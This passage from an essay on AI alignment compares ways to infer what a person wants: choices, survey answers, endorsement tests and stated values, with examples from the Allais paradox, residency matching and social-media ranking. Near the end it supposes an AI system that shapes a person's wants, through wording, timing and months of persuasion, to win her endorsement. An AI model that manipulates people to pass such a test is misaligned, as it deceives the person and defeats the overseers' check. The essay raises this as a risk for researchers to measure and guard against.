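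In Thoma's examples, someone choosing a flat wants tasteful fixtures, but taste is vague. If each flat in a long series differs from the next by one door handle, she may be indifferent between every two neighbouring flats and still clearly prefer the last to the first. No utility function can represent these preferences, so a purifier has to assign different utilities to some pair of neighbouring flats, and nothing in her taste determines which pair. She may also have no fixed rate at which she trades space against commuting, so that she takes the small central flat after an annoying journey but the large one near nature when the estate agent's office has beautiful landscapes on the walls.

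The Allais paradox, a well-known pattern in choices between gambles, is a precise example. Many people prefer €250 million for certain to a gamble that pays €1.25 billion with a probability of 10%, €250 million with a probability of 89%, and otherwise nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of €1.25 billion to an 11% chance of €250 million. Let the utility of receiving nothing be 0, of €250 million be v, and of €1.25 billion be 1. The first preference requires v > 0.89v + 0.10, so v must be above 10/11. The second requires 0.10 > 0.11v, so v must be below 10/11.

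A purifier can make such a person consistent either by raising v, which makes her more averse to risk, or by lowering it. Thoma suspects that there is often no psychological fact about which value reflects her real attitude. If there is no such fact, one definition can return v = 0.88 and another v = 0.93 without either value being a measurement error.

Thoma also warns that analysts tend to fill the gap with their own values. Advocates of nudging often assume that people really want the healthier option, and some methods for correcting choices under risk assume risk neutrality. A designer who counts every one of the smoker's cigarettes as a mistake could be doing the same, unless separate evidence shows that the smoker wants to quit.

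Kosoy allows that people may consist of several agents, or have preferences that change over time, but prefers to develop the simplest model first and extend it only where it proves inadequate. This is a reasonable research strategy, but a designer still needs a way to tell which kind of instability a test has found. More data can help, though not when the competing accounts predict the same answers. The man looking for a flat in the opening example could be asked about the 102-metre flat on several occasions. If he answers the same way each time, the analysts disagreed because they knew too little. If his answer depends on the day, as many people's did on the hard kidney questions, there may be no exact trade-off for them to find.

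To keep welfare measures faithful to people's own attitudes, Thoma prefers a framework that Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009. It ranks one option above another when a person's choices agree across contexts, and leaves the ranking open when they conflict and no clear mistake, such as a false belief, explains the conflict. The smoker resolves one day to refuse cigarettes the next evening, then accepts them when the evening comes, so the framework doesn't rank smoking against refusing unless someone can show that one of the choices is a mistake. It often leaves options unranked that a utility function would rank, but it can still guide policy where choices are consistent. Bernheim and colleagues have applied it to the default settings of pension plans.

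A designer could treat disagreements between planners the same way, by keeping only the rankings that all plausible planners share. With discount factors from 0.96 to 0.97, the smoker's pleasure lies between 44.2 and 54.4. It ranks above a holiday worth 40 and below one worth 60, but its ranking against one worth 50 is undecided. The result depends on which planners count as plausible. If the reversed planners count, no ranking is left, so the designer needs a normative assumption to exclude them. An AI system that acts on a partial ranking also needs a rule for the undecided cases, such as letting the person choose for herself.

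## Comparison with what people say they want

When a person's choices leave her preferences unclear, a tester can also ask her what she wants. The tester infers a utility function from her behaviour, asks her about the same outcomes, and checks whether her answers rank them in the same order. Noisy rationality fails this test on the smoker. The utility function inferred under it ranks smoking above refusing, but she says she wants to quit.

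Direct questions can ask for different things. A tester could ask the smoker about a hypothetical choice, such as whether she would accept a cigarette if her friend offered one tonight. Her answer is a prediction, and what she does tonight may prove it wrong. The tester could instead ask for a rating, such as how satisfied with her life she expects to be in a year if she keeps smoking. The tester could also ask what she values. If she says she wants to be someone who doesn't smoke, smoking another cigarette tonight wouldn't make that statement false.

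A smoker could truthfully answer that she would accept a cigarette if offered one, that smoking it will leave her less satisfied, and that she wants to quit. A definition meant to explain her behaviour should match her hypothetical choices. One meant to capture what is good for her should come closer to her ratings of her satisfaction, and one meant to capture what she would endorse should come closer to her stated values.

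### Hypothetical choices and real ones

Economists have often compared the value people say they place on a good with the value their behaviour implies, for goods that nobody sells, such as clean air or a day's fishing on a public lake. In contingent valuation, they describe the good to people and ask what they would pay for it. They can also infer its value, for instance from what visitors spend on travelling to the lake, or from how much more houses cost where the air is cleaner. *Contingent Valuation and Revealed Preference Methodologies* (Carson, Flores and colleagues, 1996) collected 83 studies that had done both, with 616 comparisons between the two values. The survey value was on average 0.89 times the value inferred from behaviour, and the median ratio was 0.75.

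The two methods also ranked the goods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Some of this agreement is easy to achieve because the goods varied widely in value, from a day's fishing to a house outside an earthquake zone in Los Angeles. House prices implied a premium of $5,920 for being outside the zone, and survey answers implied $4,650. When Carson and colleagues dropped the 106 comparisons with a value above 500, the rank correlation fell only to 0.72, but the ordinary correlation fell from above 0.8 to 0.60.

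They did not treat the values inferred from behaviour as the truth, because those values depend on the analyst's assumptions. Suppose a woman spends €20 on petrol and four hours on the road to fish for a day, and says the day is worth €40 to her. If the analyst ignores her time, he puts the cost of the trip at €20, and her answer looks twice as high as it should be. If he values her time at €10 an hour, he puts the cost at €60, and her answer looks a third too low. One study in the collection, by Smith, Desvousges and Fisher, deliberately varied such assumptions to show how much they matter. It supplied four of the ten largest ratios and seven of the ten smallest.

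Actual payments need fewer assumptions. Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) pooled 462 observations from 87 studies and found that hypothetical payments averaged 2.11 times the real ones, with a median of 1.41. Kanya and colleagues (2019) found an average ratio of 3.2 in 159 comparisons. These ratios are higher than those of Carson and colleagues partly because the standard of comparison is different. In the few dozen of their comparisons that used real or simulated markets, survey values were about equal to market values, not below them.

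Exaggerating every value by the same proportion would do little harm to a utility definition. If someone overstates every value by 41%, she will say that a good worth €30 to her is worth about €42, and one worth €20 about €28. The order and ratio of the two values are still right, and only comparisons with money go wrong. An AI system relying on her answers would buy the first good for €35, which is more than it is worth to her. But if she overstates some values much more than others, the order can change too. The exaggeration varies a lot between studies, with a tenth of the ratios of stated to actual value for private goods above 3.69.

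How closely answers match behaviour also depends on the question. Carson and colleagues describe a survey in which 70–75% of people said they would vote for a bond issue to improve water quality, and 73% of voters then did. In another study, 72% of the people who said they would donate to reduce acid rain in the Adirondack Mountains had done so several weeks later. Among those whom the researchers had firmly reminded that they would have to pay, 92% had donated. In Norway, only 10% of those who told interviewers from an environmental group that they would pay its membership fee did so a month later.

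The other 90% in the Norwegian result may still have valued the group's work. A pledge costs nothing, so people have a reason to promise too much. But a member's fee pays for benefits that everyone shares, so people also have a reason to let others pay. The work's value to them was probably somewhere between what they pledged and what they paid.

Researchers can reduce hypothetical bias by, for example, warning people about it or asking how certain they are of their answers. In the data of Atozou and colleagues, the median ratio was 1.08 with such corrections and 1.58 without them. The corrections are useful for predicting payments, but they can undermine the comparison as a test. *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* (2023) points out that researchers can choose among several cutoffs for how certain a person must be before her "yes" counts. If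 they choose the cutoff that brings the answers closest to the payments, they have already assumed that the payments are right, so the resulting agreement is no evidence for that assumption.

Asking people directly what they would pay may also work better than inferring it. Schmidt and Bijmolt's *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* combined 77 studies of what shoppers would pay. Indirect methods, which typically infer a price from hypothetical choices between products, overestimated real payments by 10 percentage points more than direct questions did. Many marketing researchers had assumed that indirect methods were more accurate.

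### Expected well-being and the choice of a residency

Medical graduates in the United States train for several years in a hospital programme called a residency. They rank the programmes where they had interviews, and an algorithm matches them to places. The algorithm is designed to give students no reason to misreport their preferences, and students usually think about their rankings for months. The rankings are therefore unusually good evidence of considered choice.

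Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, surveyed 561 students from 23 medical schools soon after the students had submitted their rankings of residency programmes. For each of their top four programmes, the students rated how happy they expected to be on a typical day, how satisfied they expected to be with their lives, and where they expected to be on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. They also rated nine features of each programme from 1 to 100. The researchers then used a model closely related to noisy rationality to estimate how much weight each feature had in the submitted ranking and in each kind of expected well-being.

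| Feature | Submitted ranking | Happiness | Life satisfaction | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Social life | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Location | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Career prospects | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Desirability for partner | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Suppose programme A is 20 points more prestigious than programme B, B's social life is 15 points better, and the two are otherwise alike. With the weights from the submitted rankings, A's advantage is 0.20 × 2.5 = 0.50 and B's is 0.15 × 1.6 = 0.24, so A is better. With the ladder's weights, A's advantage is 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18 and B's is 0.15 × 3.2 = 0.48, so B is better. An AI system choosing for a typical student would pick a different programme depending on which weights it used.

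The ladder nevertheless predicted choices well. When a student put two programmes on different rungs, she had ranked the one on the higher rung above the other 80% of the time. But in 16% of pairs, one programme was at least as good as the other on all nine features, so any sensible weights would favour it. If the features were unrelated, this would happen in only about 0.4% of pairs. A designer who reported only the 80% would miss that the two sets of weights disagree about choices where a student has to give up one thing for another.

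The real disagreement may be larger, because the students rated the programmes just after telling the researchers how they had ranked them, and some may have adjusted their ratings to match their rankings.

Mistaken predictions about happiness can't explain the mismatch, since both the rankings and the ratings reflect what the students expected. It also doesn't seem that the students were accepting a few hard years in exchange for a happier career. Benjamin and colleagues asked how happy they expected to be in their first ten years of work, in the rest of their careers and after retirement, and a combined score still gave different weights from the rankings. The simplest explanation is that the students wanted things other than their own well-being, such as prestige or a good place for their partners. About a sixth of them said that the ranking they submitted was not their "true preference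 order", many because of family or location. Using the true order instead did not remove the mismatch.

Benjamin and colleagues take no position on which weights are right, but a later study of two graduating classes in California does so in its title, *Medical residency match applicants undervalue factors that predict stress and burnout*. Whether the applicants undervalue these factors depends on the intended target. An applicant who accepts more stress for a famous hospital may well be making a mistake if the target is what is good for her, but if the target is what she would endorse, she may simply want the famous hospital more.

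### The posts people say they want

Social media companies apply something close to noisy rationality to millions of people every day. In 2023 Twitter, now X, ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for two minutes. This treats engaging with a post as a sign of wanting to see it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the resulting ranking with what users said they wanted.

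A study of 806 users in February 2023 collected the first ten posts that the platform's algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent posts from the accounts that user followed. The users saw all the posts in random order, without being told which list each came from, and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one. The algorithm's choices scored 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent posts overall, but 0.18 standard deviations lower among political posts.

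These differences are small. If the scores followed bell curves, a random post chosen by the algorithm would score higher than a random recent one about 52% of the time. For political posts, the figure would be about 45%. Twitter's experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm. The extra time is therefore poor evidence that users are seeing more of what they say they want. The algorithm also chose posts that were angrier and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, which may be why users liked its political choices less.

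Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's posts, about twenty per user, by the user's own answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it left out posts from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. It contained about as many attacks on the other side as before. This may be partly because the pool of posts was small and the engagement algorithm had chosen half of it, which may have left few civil posts from opponents to pick.

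The users' answers favoured their own political side, and it is hard to say whether this was a bias or a value. Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues had found that ranking Facebook posts by stated preference showed users fewer posts from their own racial or religious group, which suggests that favouring that group was an automatic reaction. But the Twitter result suggests that in politics people may prefer their own side even on reflection. If so, a definition meant to capture what they would endorse should include that preference, even if the designer dislikes it.

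A more recent experiment, reported by Northwestern University (2026), tested whether people miss the posts that engagement ranking would have shown them. Over two months, researchers surveyed participants every week and compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, and a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post very often. This last feed cut exposure to toxic content without reducing enjoyment of the platform.

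### Whether the answers are a sound standard

Asking people what they want is a weak test of a definition if their answers do not express a stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many of the human judgements used to train language models are not preferences at all. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people answer survey questions even when they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. Psychologists have found that people often form a preference only when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind.

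Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these effects in two public datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In the first, one person rated the same exchange of greetings between a user and a model 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the second, one person rated two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0 for harm. When the same person rated two very similar items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in the first dataset and 36% in the second.

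They sort the answers into four groups and propose a different treatment for each:

- Non-attitudes, where the person has no view, should count for little or nothing.
- Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot, contain some information, but developers should use them with caution and improve the questions.
- Measurement artefacts come from faults in the task or careless reading, and call for fixing the task or screening the raters.
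- Genuine preferences, which stay much the same over time and under different wordings, are the ones to train on.

To see how common each group was, they classified 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange differently by at least 15 points. They counted 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. These proportions describe only inconsistent answers, so they don't show that most answers overall are non-attitudes.

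Weighting answers by their consistency can change the result a lot. In the second dataset, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether this would produce better models. One reason to doubt it is that someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 can't contradict herself by 15 points, while someone who uses the whole scale easily can. Part of the link between consistency and severity may therefore come from how raters use the scale, and the filter may remove people with moderate views as well as people with no views.

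Consistency also doesn't prove that an answer means what the designer thinks it means. A person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who always takes it to mean "comforting" would both pass a consistency test, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. The smoker would be even harder to classify if she said every morning that she wants to quit and every evening that one more won't hurt. A tester who compares only answers from the same time of day will accept both, while one who compares mornings with evenings will distrust both. Before using consistency as evidence, the tester has to decide which occasions should produce the same answer.

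Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. This objection applies even to people whose answers never change. Some values use thick concepts, such as "considerate" or "cruel", which describe and evaluate at the same time. If a person refuses to read her sister's diary because it would be a betrayal, we can also infer something about how she would treat a friend's letters or a colleague's emails, which we couldn't infer from her preference about the diary alone.

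Like Thoma, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people always have exact trade-offs between their values. Someone made to choose between time with her children and a more important job will give an answer, and the utility function may match it. But the match would show only that the two values had been forced onto one scale in both her answer and the function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think learning a reward function suits narrow tasks, where people are willing to make such trade-offs.

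Few alignment researchers offer an alternative standard. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

### What agreement and disagreement show

If a utility function inferred from someone's behaviour ranks two outcomes differently from her answers, and both rankings are meant to capture the same thing, at least one ranking is wrong, but the comparison can't show which. A tester could ask her which ranking she accepts, but that would test what she endorses.

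Agreement can be strong evidence, especially when the two sources tend to err in opposite directions. Behaviour probably overstates how much the smoker wants to smoke, because she gives in to temptation. Her answers may overstate how much she wants to quit, because people expect smokers to say so. Suppose that behaviour indicates "smoke" 95% of the time if she really wants to smoke, and 40% of the time even if she wants to quit. Suppose her answers have the opposite slant, indicating "quit" 95% of the time if she wants to quit and 40% of the time if she wants to smoke. If the errors are otherwise independent and we start from even odds, the possible results are:

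| Behaviour | Answers | Chance if she wants to quit | Chance if she wants to smoke | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit | Quit | 0.57 | 0.02 | 28.5 to 1 for quitting |
| Smoke | Smoke | 0.02 | 0.57 | 28.5 to 1 for smoking |
| Smoke | Quit | 0.38 | 0.38 | Even |
| Quit | Smoke | 0.03 | 0.03 | Even |

If two behavioural measures both lean towards "smoke", their agreement on it would be much weaker evidence. Even if their errors were independent, the odds that she wants to smoke would be only 0.95² to 0.40², or about 5.6 to 1.

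The smoker's case is in the third row. She smokes and says she wants to quit, which we would expect whether she wants to smoke or to quit, so the odds stay even. If she started refusing cigarettes when nobody was watching, her case would move to the first row, and we would have strong evidence that she wants to quit.

When two estimates of a value in money are biased in opposite directions, the true value lies between them. Suppose a person says she would pay €42 for an environmental group's work but actually pays €30. If we believe that the pledge is too high and the payment too low, the work is worth between €30 and €42 to her. If she had pledged €32, the range would be only €2 wide. Without a belief about the direction of each bias, the two figures would set no limits on the value. The belief is easy to defend for donations, because people have obvious incentives to promise too much and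 pay too little. In the smoker's case, it requires us to call her evening cigarettes a lapse, which is part of what we were testing.

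## Endorsement by the person concerned

When what the smoker does in the evenings conflicts with her survey answers, a tester can ask her about the conflict. In a test of endorsement, the tester shows her a result that someone has already worked out, such as "your choices rank smoking above refusing", whereas an ordinary survey just asks what she wants. The tester then asks whether the ranking is hers or whether some of those choices were mistakes. She can accept the ranking, reject it, or go back and change the choices. Her response tells the tester how she judges the evidence about her, which the tester can't learn from her behavior or her survey answers.

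### Kosoy's argument from recognised mistakes

Kosoy observes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that people mostly change irrational behaviour once they learn about it, which is a reason to expect such judgements to be informative. If people wanted to behave that way, learning about it would give them no reason to change, so Kosoy attributes the behaviour to limited computation or information, or to noise.

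Kosoy cites no experiments, but the argument makes predictions. If people make a mistake because they lack time or information, explaining it should lead them to revise their choices in one direction. If their choices are just noisy, asking again should change consistent choices as often as inconsistent ones. If their choices express what they want, they will keep them after reading the explanation.

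### Who accepts Savage's axiom

Leonard Savage was an early example. In 1952 Maurice Allais gave him a version of the two choices in the Allais paradox, and Savage, like many people, gave answers that violated an axiom of his own theory. The axiom, called the sure-thing principle or independence, implies that a result two gambles share should not affect the choice between them. In the version with €250 million, the gambles in each pair share an 89% chance of the same result. Without it, both pairs offer the same choice, between an 11% chance of €250 million and a 10% chance of €1.25 billion. After thinking it over, Savage kept his preference for the certain prize, reversed his other choice and wrote that he had corrected an error.

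Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same in *Who accepts Savage's axiom?* (1974). They asked 29 people to make both choices, gave each person an argument against their position, and asked again. After reading the arguments, 17 of the 29 chose as Allais predicted. In another experiment, people rated the arguments before choosing. They rated Allais's argument higher but then mostly chose as Savage's axiom requires. The groups were small and no money was at stake, but the results don't support the idea that people abandon the Allais pattern once someone explains it.

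Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, cite a recent repetition of this experiment with real payments. Of its 147 participants, 60 violated the axiom at first. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of them (53%) switched to obeying the axiom. The other 87 read Allais's argument, and 33 of them (38%) switched to violating the axiom. The number of violators hardly changed, from 60 to 61, but the direction of the violations did. Before the arguments, they were spread fairly evenly between the two possible directions. Afterwards, 50 people violated the axiom in the direction Allais predicted and 11 in the opposite direction, for which nobody had offered a reason.

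This fits Kosoy's argument for the violations that nobody could defend, since people mostly gave those up. But for the Allais pattern, many people changed their minds in the direction of whichever argument they saw. A tester who had shown everyone only Savage's argument would have concluded that most violations are mistakes.

### Choosing a rule, breaking it and revising

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to let participants confront themselves. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first looked at rules for choosing between gambles, with the gambles shown as coloured circles. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. One rule was that if you pick black from black, grey and white, you also pick black when only black and grey are on offer. The rules included six standard axioms and,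 as a control, the opposite of each, which in this example would pick grey. Between 82% and 90% of participants let each standard axiom choose for them, compared with an average of 11% for the opposites.

The participants then made 33 choices, many of which had produced violations in previous studies. Participants who had wanted a rule broke it 30% of the time and the others broke it 24% of the time, so wanting a rule did not help people follow it. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their choices. In one example, the black option was a 20% chance of $10, grey was a 40% chance of $6 and white was a 20% chance of $7. A participant might pick black from all three but grey when white was missing, although white is plainly worse than black. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing, and any of her decisions could determine her payment.

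The table shows what people did. The last column gives the share of conflicts with the opposite rule in which people changed their choices to fit that rule.

| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict | Changed choices to fit the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives: an unchosen option makes no difference | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% of 42 |
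| Consistency: choose the same way each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% of 7 |
| Transitivity: A over B and B over C means A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% of 22 |
| Branch independence: replacing one shared result with another changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% of 8 |
| Independence: mixing both gambles with the same third gamble changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% of 29 |
| Dominance: take the gamble with the better chance of beating every amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% of 16 |
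| All | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 20% of 124 |

When people removed a conflict, they kept the axiom and corrected their choices in about four cases out of five. With the opposite rules, they kept the rule and corrected their choices in about one case out of three. This is what Kosoy's argument predicts. People probably left some conflicts unresolved because they were tired. In a version of the experiment that charged participants $1 to keep control of a choice, they faced more conflicts and left 33% unresolved on their first opportunity and 65% on their last.

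The opposite rules matter because people who change their choices to fit a rule may simply be complying with it. It therefore helps to compare how often people change their choices to fit a rule with how often they do so to fit its opposite. For irrelevant alternatives the ratio is 78 to 14, or more than 5 to 1. For independence it is 34 to 24, which is weak evidence that people accept the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence online with 500 people, and 31% changed their choices to fit the axiom while 31% changed them to fit its opposite. People who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices twice as often as they dropped the axiom (36% against 17%), while high scorers did both about equally often (27% and 30%). If better reasoning led people to accept independence, one would expect high scorers to favor changing their choices more strongly than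 low scorers did.

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data, allowing for repeated observations from each participant. They found clear evidence that people treat violations as mistakes only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. The absence of clear evidence for consistency and branch independence may reflect too little data, since the control groups had seven and eight cases. Their own online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, with smaller effects. They suspect that people fail to notice violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out. The data would look the same if people had considered those axioms and rejected them, so telling the two explanations apart requires a different kind of experiment.

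### Violations people stand by

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd opposite rules had made the standard axioms look better than they are. They left the opposites out, called the axioms "choice assistants", and used gambles for which a person might have a reason to break the axiom. One pair pays as follows, depending on a number drawn at random:

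| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30, and A has a higher chance of paying at least €9 (62% against 58%), so dominance requires choosing A. But if the last column comes up, someone who chose A gets nothing and knows that B would have paid €30. In an earlier study that offered this choice with amounts a third as large, in pounds, 42% of 90 people chose B.

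Participants could revise all their choices, including those that broke no axiom. Endorsement of the axioms at the start ranged from about 40% to over 80%. Among the violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly interpret, about 70% were deliberate and the rest were mistakes. Deliberate violations clearly outnumbered mistakes for every axiom except dominance. The researchers could classify almost half of the participants. Of these, 24% never broke an axiom, 24% did so only by mistake, and 52% broke at least one deliberately.

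The 70% probably overstates how many violations people would defend. Herweg and colleagues count a violation as a mistake if the person changes her choices and ends up endorsing the axiom, and as intentional if she keeps violating the axiom and ends up not endorsing it. So if someone who never wanted the axiom clicks through the revision screens without reading them, her violations count as intentional. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked only people who had selected an axiom to reconsider their violations of it, so their design errs toward understating how many violations people would defend.

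Deliberate violations don't necessarily rule out a utility function. If a participant takes B to avoid regret, "€0" and "€0, having just missed €30" are different outcomes to her, and a function that scores them separately can represent her choice without any violation. Her refusal to revise that choice can therefore show a designer that the list of outcomes was too coarse. It matters that she gives the reason herself, because a designer who may split outcomes whenever a choice looks odd can explain any choice.

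### Reconsidering choices about retirement

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, studied more realistic choices by asking 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments for retirement, with outcomes described as yearly spending from age 65. Some questions presented the same gamble in different ways, for instance as a single draw or as a sequence of two. When a student answered such a pair differently, the researchers showed both answers on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both or to choose differently. The student could then change either answer, both or neither.

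Among the 237 students who returned for another session two to four weeks later, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%, and cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. About half the time, the researchers gave students the same chance to revise pairs that were already consistent. Students revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs and only 1.9% of the consistent ones, so they were not switching at random. The comparison is weaker evidence against a wish to please, because a student who sees two different answers side by side may guess that the researchers want them to match.

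One axiom concerns whether outcomes that could have happened, but no longer can, should affect a choice. The students' rate of inconsistency on this axiom didn't fall at all over repeated rounds of reconsideration. This makes their revisions elsewhere more credible, since students who were only trying to please would presumably have revised these choices too.

### From consistent choices to a utility function

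Axioms only restrict how a person's preferences fit together. The smoker who resolves in the morning to refuse cigarettes but smokes in the evening could make her choices consistent by giving up either the cigarettes or the resolution. Either change would satisfy every axiom in these experiments, although the two changes correspond to utility functions that imply opposite policies.

A person's utility function depends on which of the conflicting choices they give up. On the scale used earlier for the Allais paradox, where €1.25 billion has a utility of 1, Savage's revision put the utility of €250 million above 10/11. Someone who instead changed the other choice, taking the gamble over the certain prize, would put it below 10/11. Both people accept the same axiom, but they would want different investments.

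Nielsen and Rehbeck did not study the direction of such changes, because they had picked their questions to produce violations. Benjamin and colleagues did, in the retirement experiment. They estimated that the variance of random error in the students' choices fell by 70%, which makes a typical error about 45% smaller. Average risk aversion did not change systematically, though the estimates were noisy. Reconsidering seems to have made each student's attitude to risk easier to measure without making the group as a whole more or less risk averse.

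These experiments suggest a stricter use of endorsement than asking whether someone likes a result. A utility definition with a planner implies which of a person's choices were errors, and a tester can check whether those are the choices she disowns. Noisy rationality implies that the smoker's two refusals in ten evenings were errors, while the hyperbolic account implies that the eight cigarettes were. Both accounts made the same predictions about those evenings, but if she looks over the record and disowns the cigarettes, noisy rationality fails the test. The tester should ask at several times of day, because the smoker may disown different choices in the evening.

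### Values that a system has put into words

Choices between gambles reveal little about how a person values honesty, friendship or religion. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to elicit such values directly in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). A chatbot interviewed each participant about how an AI system should respond to a contentious request, such as one for advice about an abortion. It then wrote a "values card" describing what the participant seemed to pay attention to in such a situation, and the participant could correct the card. Participants also compared other people's cards and judged whether someone who moved from one value to another had become wiser.

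In a representative sample of 500 Americans, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well. Almost as many thought the final result was fair, even if others didn't vote their value the wisest. These figures measure satisfaction with the process, and a person can be satisfied with a description that would fit almost anyone. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch, which each believed was written for them individually. On average, they rated its accuracy at more than 4 out of 5.

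The remedy is the one Nielsen and Rehbeck used for axioms. Some participants should receive a card written for someone else, without knowing it. If people accept their own card 90% of the time and a stranger's 75% of the time, accepting a card raises the odds that it is accurate by a factor of only 1.2. If they accept a stranger's card 15% of the time, the factor is 6. People accept their own card 90% of the time in both cases, so that rate alone can't distinguish them.

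### When people are wrong about their own values

Wentworth and Lorell argue in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* that people often don't know what they value. For example, someone may say that a thing she thought she wanted disappointed her when she tried it, or that a long pursuit was only a social script. Wentworth and Lorell take such remarks at face value, as reports that she had false beliefs about her values. On their view, a person's values are a structure in her mind, and her words and choices are useful but imperfect evidence of it. Her endorsement of a definition would then also express a belief about her values, so she could reject a definition that is right.

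They propose that people learn about their values from reward, the brain's signals of pleasure or disgust, the way they learn about anything else from evidence. Their example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. A man enjoys them and concludes that he values them. He then learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgust, and lowers his estimate of how much he values them. When he reflects that he would feel disgust at any insect in his mouth, whatever his values, he raises his estimate partway back.

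For example, suppose he is initially 30% confident that eating escamoles goes against his values. If he felt disgust at 90% of the things that went against his values and 10% of the things that didn't, feeling it would raise his confidence to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. If he knows that insects disgust him whether or not eating them goes against his values, his disgust is not evidence and he stays at 30%. The smoker could similarly discount the pleasure of a cigarette as an effect of nicotine. But she has to decide which feelings to explain away, and someone who thinks pleasure is what matters would decide differently.

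The best reply to the objection is that the objection itself relies on endorsement. The evidence that someone was wrong about her values is that she now says so, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that they are using stated values as a proxy there. If later judgements are better because they rest on more experience, a tester can ask the person again after she has tried what the definition recommends, and give more weight to the judgements she still holds. For example, a smoker who has never gone a month without cigarettes knows less about whether she wants to quit than one who has.

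### When the question produces the answer

The Osnabrück participants who read an argument for or against Savage's axiom show how easily a tester can influence endorsement.

In that repetition of Slovic and Tversky's experiment, a single paragraph of argument changed the choices of more than a third of each group. An AI system that benefits when the person says "yes, that is what I want" would have much stronger means of persuasion. It could choose the wording, timing and examples, and over months it could change what the person wants until it matches the inferred utility function.

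Kosoy's protocol for learning a user's values avoids this by using only evidence from the user's past, before the AI system starts to run, so the system can't influence it. But few people have ever been shown their inferred preferences and asked to judge them, so the protocol has to rely on occasions when they caught themselves in a mistake, such as the smoker throwing away her pack.

A defender of endorsement can reply that influence is measurable. Experimenters can offer every direction of revision equally, include cases with nothing to correct, and test how often people accept a false result. They can also present both sides of an argument, although in one related experiment people switched about as often after reading both arguments as after reading only the opposing one. If the test is of an AI system, someone other than the system should write the questions, and developers should keep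 the answers out of its training, because endorsements are worthless as a test if the system has learned to obtain them. These precautions are easier to maintain in a test that researchers run once than in a system that talks to the person every day.

### When the judge has to be better than the person

If people judge badly because they are tired, ignorant or easily led, a designer may prefer the judgement they would give under ideal conditions. Benjamin and colleagues rely on a mild version of this idea. They assume that their students' reconsidered choices are closer to those the students would make with full deliberation and no errors of reasoning. The full version defines what a person wants as what they would choose after idealised deliberation, and philosophers have found several difficulties with it.

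David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no single judge could be fully informed about all the lives a person might lead. To know what a life is like, one may have to live it, and some lives depend on not knowing the others. A judge who remembers a career in the city can't also know first-hand what it is like to live contentedly in a village without ever considering leaving. Making her forget each life before she starts the next doesn't solve the problem, because at the end she still has to compare them all from some perspective.

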